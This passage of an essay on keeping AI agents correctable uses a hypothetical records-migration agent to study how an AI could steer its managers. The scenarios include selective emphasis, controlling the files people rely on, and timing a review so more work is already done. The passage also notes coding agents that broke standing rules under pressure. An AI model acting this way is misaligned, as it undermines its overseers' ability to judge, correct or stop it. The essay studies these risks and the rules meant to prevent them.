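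The harder problem is getting information that doesn't come from the agent. The reporter can get a price from B and count the departments still to move, but may have to ask the agent whether A has been corrupting records. Carey and Everitt mention several ways to help people notice when they should stop an agent, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or training the agent to explain the plan's consequences. An adviser arguing for B would at least have a reason to search the agent's files for faults, but it could only use what it found, and the agent chose much of what went into those files.

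The reporter should also word the question and set its date. The question should be which system the managers want, given what each would cost from here, because "Shall we carry on?" makes them likely to think about the work they would be abandoning. If the agent sets the date, it can finish more of A before the managers are asked.

### Written rules

Developers can also tell an agent not to manipulate anyone. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Its 2025 versions prohibited models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis, and let a later instruction override an earlier one from a source with the same authority. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also rules out manipulation, and advises pausing for human confirmation before a destructive action.

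These rules fit the records case closely, but the migration agent might not see that they apply to it. Its score goes up when the company ends up satisfied, so it could regard a report full of audit trails as good service with no agenda. The section on changed commands showed that the rule about later instructions leaves the agent free to influence what the later instruction will be.

Soares and colleagues doubt that prohibitions can solve the problem for very capable agents, because such agents would have a reason to look for loopholes that let them mislead people. They compare this approach to stopping a toaster from burning bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has a reason to mislead.

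The fall from 73% to 1% in Hudson's test suggests that today's models are more obedient than that argument assumes. But that test involved a short task and an instruction about one specific act, whereas a migration lasts for months. The coding agents described earlier became more likely to break standing rules as their work built up and they came under pressure from their surroundings.

Rules about acts that can be checked would probably work better than a general ban on manipulation. For example, a company could forbid any non-refundable payment for A between the day a rival system appears and the day of the review. It could enforce this rule by checking the dates on invoices, without having to decide whether a report about audit trails was fair.
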